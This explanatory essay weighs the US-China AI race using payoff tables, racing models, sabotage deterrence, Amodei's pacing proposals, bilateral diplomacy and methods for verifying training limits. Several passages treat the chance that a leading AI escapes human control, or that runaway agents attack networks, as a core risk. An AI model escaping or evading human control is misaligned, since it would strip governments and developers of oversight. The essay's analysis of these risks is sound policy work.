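According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), Beijing is preparing safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to deployment, but has set no date. If the standards become binding and apply to training, they could slow Chinese developers in a way that the 2023 rules did not. For now, the objectors are right that China has no close equivalent of SB 53's duties on catastrophic risk, although a Chinese chatbot faces a much stricter test before its public launch than an American one.

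## Whether second place means defeat and both countries could slow down together

The China objection also depends on the claims that finishing second would be disastrous and that an agreement with Beijing is impossible. Both are harder to test than the size of the lead, because no country has yet lost an AI race or sent inspectors into a rival's AI laboratories.

### What a lead would bring

People who think second place would be fatal usually expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. In *The free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thinks authoritarian states could use it for world conquest.

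On this view, a month's lead will represent far more progress than it does now. Ho and colleagues estimate that training methods become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a three-month lead makes the leader's methods about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. Suppose that AI systems doing research then make the leader's progress ten times faster, and that the follower reaches the same stage three months later. By then the leader has made two and a half years of progress at the current pace, and its methods are about 88 times as efficient as the follower's. The tenfold figure is invented, and the real one could be much lower, because experiments need chips however quickly AI systems can design them.

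Jeffrey Ding draws the opposite lesson from history in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rose to dominance by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it or leading the newest industry mattered less. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and training many ordinary engineers to use them. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it was strong in electronics and memory chips, but Japan was slower to adopt computers in the rest of its economy and never did. If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a few months early matters much less than decades of training and investment.

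Ding's cases are about economic power, but a weapon can matter long before it raises productivity. On military power, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, rightly asks whether the leader's system can defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether it works outside a test, and whether its advantage will survive the next model release. An AI that could disable American weapons in ways American systems could neither detect nor repair would be a grave threat, but a higher leaderboard score would not be. Even with better AI, drones still need factories, minerals and trained crews. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes American policy for resting on fear of the "unspecified advantages" China would gain by reaching AGI first.

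Each view predicts different events:

| | If a lead becomes decisive | If spreading the technology decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models | Widens once AI does most of the research | Stays at some months, or closes |
| Copying | Followers can no longer keep up by copying | Followers keep catching up cheaply |
| Economic gains | Go mainly to whoever owns the best model | Go to countries whose firms and workers can use AI |
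| Military effect | An attack succeeds before defenders can adapt | Defenders patch and adapt |

So far the evidence fits Ding better. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. But the leaders have not pulled further ahead on Epoch AI's index, where the best open-weight models have stayed about four months behind all year. This is weak evidence about the future, because the index leaves out private models and Aschenbrenner's argument is about a stage that AI has not reached.

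### When racing is the best reply

Even if second place is very bad, both countries might prefer to slow down together. The table shows when, using invented payoffs. Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one, and higher is better. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it 2, and joint restraint 7 to each country. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 6 on average.

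| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 7, 7 | 2, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by racing and 7 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 6 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is better whatever China does, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 6 when they could have had 7. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side gains by breaking it.

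Now suppose that whoever wins a race might lose control of its AI, which would leave both countries with nothing. If the chance of this is p, every payoff that involves racing shrinks by a factor of 1 − p. With p at 40%, the table becomes:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 7, 7 | 1.2, 6 |
| **US races** | 6, 1.2 | 3.6, 3.6 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China does too, but it still does better by racing if China races. Each country prefers joint restraint but fears being the only one to hold back, so the problem is trust. An agreement can last because neither side gains by breaking it as long as it expects the other to comply.

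The change happens where racing alone stops being better than joint restraint. If W is the value of winning, R the value of joint restraint and D the value of a disaster, the dividing line is:

p = (W − R) / (W − D)

With W = 10, R = 7 and D = 0, the threshold is 30%. But setting D at 0 makes losing control of AI only slightly worse than coming second. Someone who thinks it could mean extinction might set D at −90, which lowers the threshold to 3%. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5%, which is above that threshold, although the question was not specifically about a race.

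Even above the line, each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back. In the second table, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 71% sure that China will. If p were 60%, it would need to be only 35% sure. Inspections help by raising that confidence.

The China objection is therefore strongest for someone who believes that a lead would be decisive and that AI will be easy to control. Someone who doubts that AI can be controlled has a reason to want a deal, and someone who agrees with Ding has less to fear from losing. But the decision to race depends on what the leaders themselves believe. A president who considers the danger a "hoax" believes he is in the situation shown in the first table, and he will want to race even if Xi Jinping believes they are in the second.

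More elaborate models disagree about whether danger makes players less likely to race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting. The second table shows a similar result. If China is certain to race, the chance of disaster is 40% whether or not the United States races too, so making the disaster worse does not change the best American response.

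That result assumes that a second racer adds no danger, and even a small added danger can reverse it. With D at −90, the United States would do better to hold back, even alone, if joining the race raised the chance of disaster from 40% to 43%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds severe problems with racing on grounds of national interest alone.

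### How much safety racers give up

The payoff table allows only two choices, but a developer can also be a little less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), which later work on AI races often starts from. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main parts. There are n teams. Each has a capability c between 0 and μ, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a team's score is:

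score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds transformative AI first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. If it does, the winner gets a payoff of 1. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

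Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Being more careful makes a win more likely to end well but less likely to happen, and these effects balance when every team chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader can be careful up to the point where the runner-up would rather gamble on beating it than accept its victory, which gives s = Δ/e, again up to 1. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

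| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely, because each has less chance of winning if it is careful. More enmity between the teams also raises the risk. Surprisingly, so can knowing each other's progress, because two teams that discover they are nearly level both know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing, which supports Anthropic's claim that a lead leaves room for safety.

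The teams in the model learn about capability, but they cannot see each other's safety measures or agree on a minimum. A benchmark showing that two countries are nearly tied is the kind of information that raises the risk in the model, but the model does not cover an inspection confirming that both are being careful. It therefore does not follow that the United States and China should tell each other nothing. The model also has a single winner and a single round, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down, although OpenAI lost time in 2026 because its models were not safe enough. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

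How long a race lasts matters too. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development as a series of steps, with careful developers using more resources and moving more slowly. When a few steps are enough to win, developers that ignore safety come out ahead. But regulation improves the outcome only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race too much caution can leave society worse off. Two people who accept this model could still want different rules if one expects superintelligence within two years and the other expects it in thirty.

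### Sabotage as a deterrent

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons against one. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if China shared those assumptions, it would have to respond as the United States got close. The paper concludes that a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy at home. It calls the situation a trust dilemma, as in the second table, and considers cooperation achievable.

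This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner because it accepts his premises. It is weaker against politicians who want to win markets or keep a modest military edge, since China has no reason to start a war over those. Even if both countries would be better off with a deal, the argument doesn't show how either could trust the other to keep it.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the sabotage they warned of could also restrain both sides. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would start by hacking or covertly spoiling the training run, and would attack data centres as a last resort. If both sides expect this, neither should make the bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If sabotage had an even chance of turning a lone racer's victory into a defeat, the racer's expected payoff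 in the first payoff table would fall from 10 to 6. Joint restraint would then be the better choice even if there were no danger of AI escaping control.

The proposal has drawn several replies, including one from David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes it would need to work as deterrence. A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, and there is no agreed point at which ordinary training becomes a bid for dominance. The doctrine also threatens a first strike in peacetime over something that has not happened yet, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Even if sabotage wrecks the chips, it may not end a project, because the researchers keep their knowledge and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

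The risk of a real war is the most serious objection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, adds that a large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time and push it to act while it still could.

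### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's pacing plan of September 2026 combines restraint at home with an attempt to involve China. It has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where antitrust law stands in the way.
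3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

In 2023 he thought calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

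Amodei is much more cautious about China. Bauschard quotes a passage in which Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, he argues, those projects would take the lead and run the risks that American companies were avoiding. If the projects survived those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard accuses him of fearing that AI will escape control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. The accusation is unfair because the passage allows for both outcomes.

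A bigger problem for the plan is that the American lead is short. Most estimates put it at three to seven months, so democracies slowing down alone could not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. The rest of the time would have to come from China joining in, tighter chip controls, or the slowdown spreading to Chinese developers. *America First* suggests that coordination among American laboratories might be enough, because Chinese models build on American ones, but it calls this speculation and says the effect should be measured.

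Amodei had been more pessimistic in January. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could see no way to persuade them to stop. He proposed denying them chips and using the time this gained. By September he wanted governments to attempt coordination as well. He did change his position, but less than it appears, since he wanted to pace development rather than stop it and has never given up on export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

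That second essay proposes a law with a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a longer slowdown, estimates the effects of both versions. In the group's model, the 60-to-90-day rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

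If the estimates of the American lead are roughly right and the rule applied only to American companies, a two-month delay would use up between a quarter and two-thirds of that lead. On most estimates, a five-month delay would use up all of it. The China objection is therefore reasonable against a waiting period, but not against SB 53.

Lifland accepts the point about the lead but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because America gives up time by pausing, but China could use that time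 to advance and still refuse a deal. A pause of a few weeks would limit the time lost.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar criticism of Amodei's earlier idea of an alliance of democracies. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and countries left outside would have little reason to open their laboratories or regard the rules as legitimate.

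### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Such insight makes talks attractive even to a government that wants to win the race, although it also gives the other side a reason to say less.

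American and Chinese teams discussed AI again days before Xi's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. At the summit, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as item seven. The White House announced almost the same thing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side. The clearest difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

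China has publicly welcomed talks, calling the dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Welcoming talks does not mean endorsing Amodei's plan, which would keep Chinese companies short of chips while asking them to slow down. Since 2025 Beijing has promoted its own proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

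CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but says analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their worry has a good precedent in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An incident channel could be very useful if a swarm of runaway AI agents hit Chinese networks and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack, but it does nothing to slow either country down.

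Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither side can easily check whether the other is complying, and it doesn't limit how capable a model may become. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, which Bessent's account does not mention.

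At the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi had little to lose by saying this, since a country that is behind gains when the one ahead slows down. But his statement makes it harder to say that China refuses to talk, and the United States could test whether he means it by offering specific terms.

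Wider diplomacy has produced less. France arranged a session of the UN Security Council on 23 September about malicious use of AI and loss of control over it. Roytburg reported that Altman, Amodei and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio were due to speak, and that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had been invited. The Council is a good place for rival developers to meet, but it cannot impose a slowdown on the United States or China because each can veto its resolutions.

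Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

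### What inspectors could check and what they could miss

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. In response, IFP recommended, among other things, using the dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. This preparation makes sense even for a government that has not decided whether it wants an agreement.

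Inspectors could check large data centres fairly well. A three-month training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 45 megawatts with cooling and other equipment, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. Such a site needs power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inside a declared site, inspectors could count chips and monitor the traffic between them to detect training, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate customers.

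Inspectors could also test whether a developer is telling the truth about a training run. In a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on. The developer hands over a record of its training, and inspectors rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results match the saved copies. Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 1% of the chips at a site, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

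Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about 20 such runs at once. To declare them, Beijing would have to admit that Chinese firms had bought them illegally, and Washington would have to let China keep them or give it another reason to declare them. As training becomes more efficient, a hidden site could also be smaller. A cluster of 150 chips draws about 200 kilowatts and would not stand out from the air.

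Some violations leave no sign outside the laboratory. Satellites cannot detect a better algorithm, a stolen set of weights, or engineers using a finished model to design the next one. This is a serious weakness of a treaty that relies on a waiting period, because a rival would need access to a company's internal records to know when the wait began and whether the company respected it. A limit on compute used for research is somewhat easier to check, although reinforcement learning looks a lot like serving customers because it makes models generate huge numbers of answers.

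Amodei relies on evaluators inside each company, but neither government is likely to let the other's citizens work inside its best laboratory, where they could learn the methods they came to monitor. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and let the other side test the evaluators' equipment and procedures. Cold War inspectors solved a similar problem by checking what left through a factory's gates, without the right to roam its production lines. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Checking the gates would not be enough at an AI laboratory, because model weights can be sent out over a network.

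The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme into the largest in history after signing it. Someone who expects China to cheat can fairly cite this against an AI agreement that relies on promises, such as the one on military decisions.

An agreement could work even if inspectors missed some violations, as long as they caught cheating before it gave one country a bigger lead than the other could tolerate. How big a lead that is depends on what a lead is worth. If Ding is right, a hidden project that put China a few months ahead would be an annoyance, and fairly loose inspection would be enough. If Aschenbrenner is right, a few months could be decisive, so the agreement would need strict limits on research as well as on chips, and each country would have to give outsiders much more access to its laboratories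 than either has yet offered.
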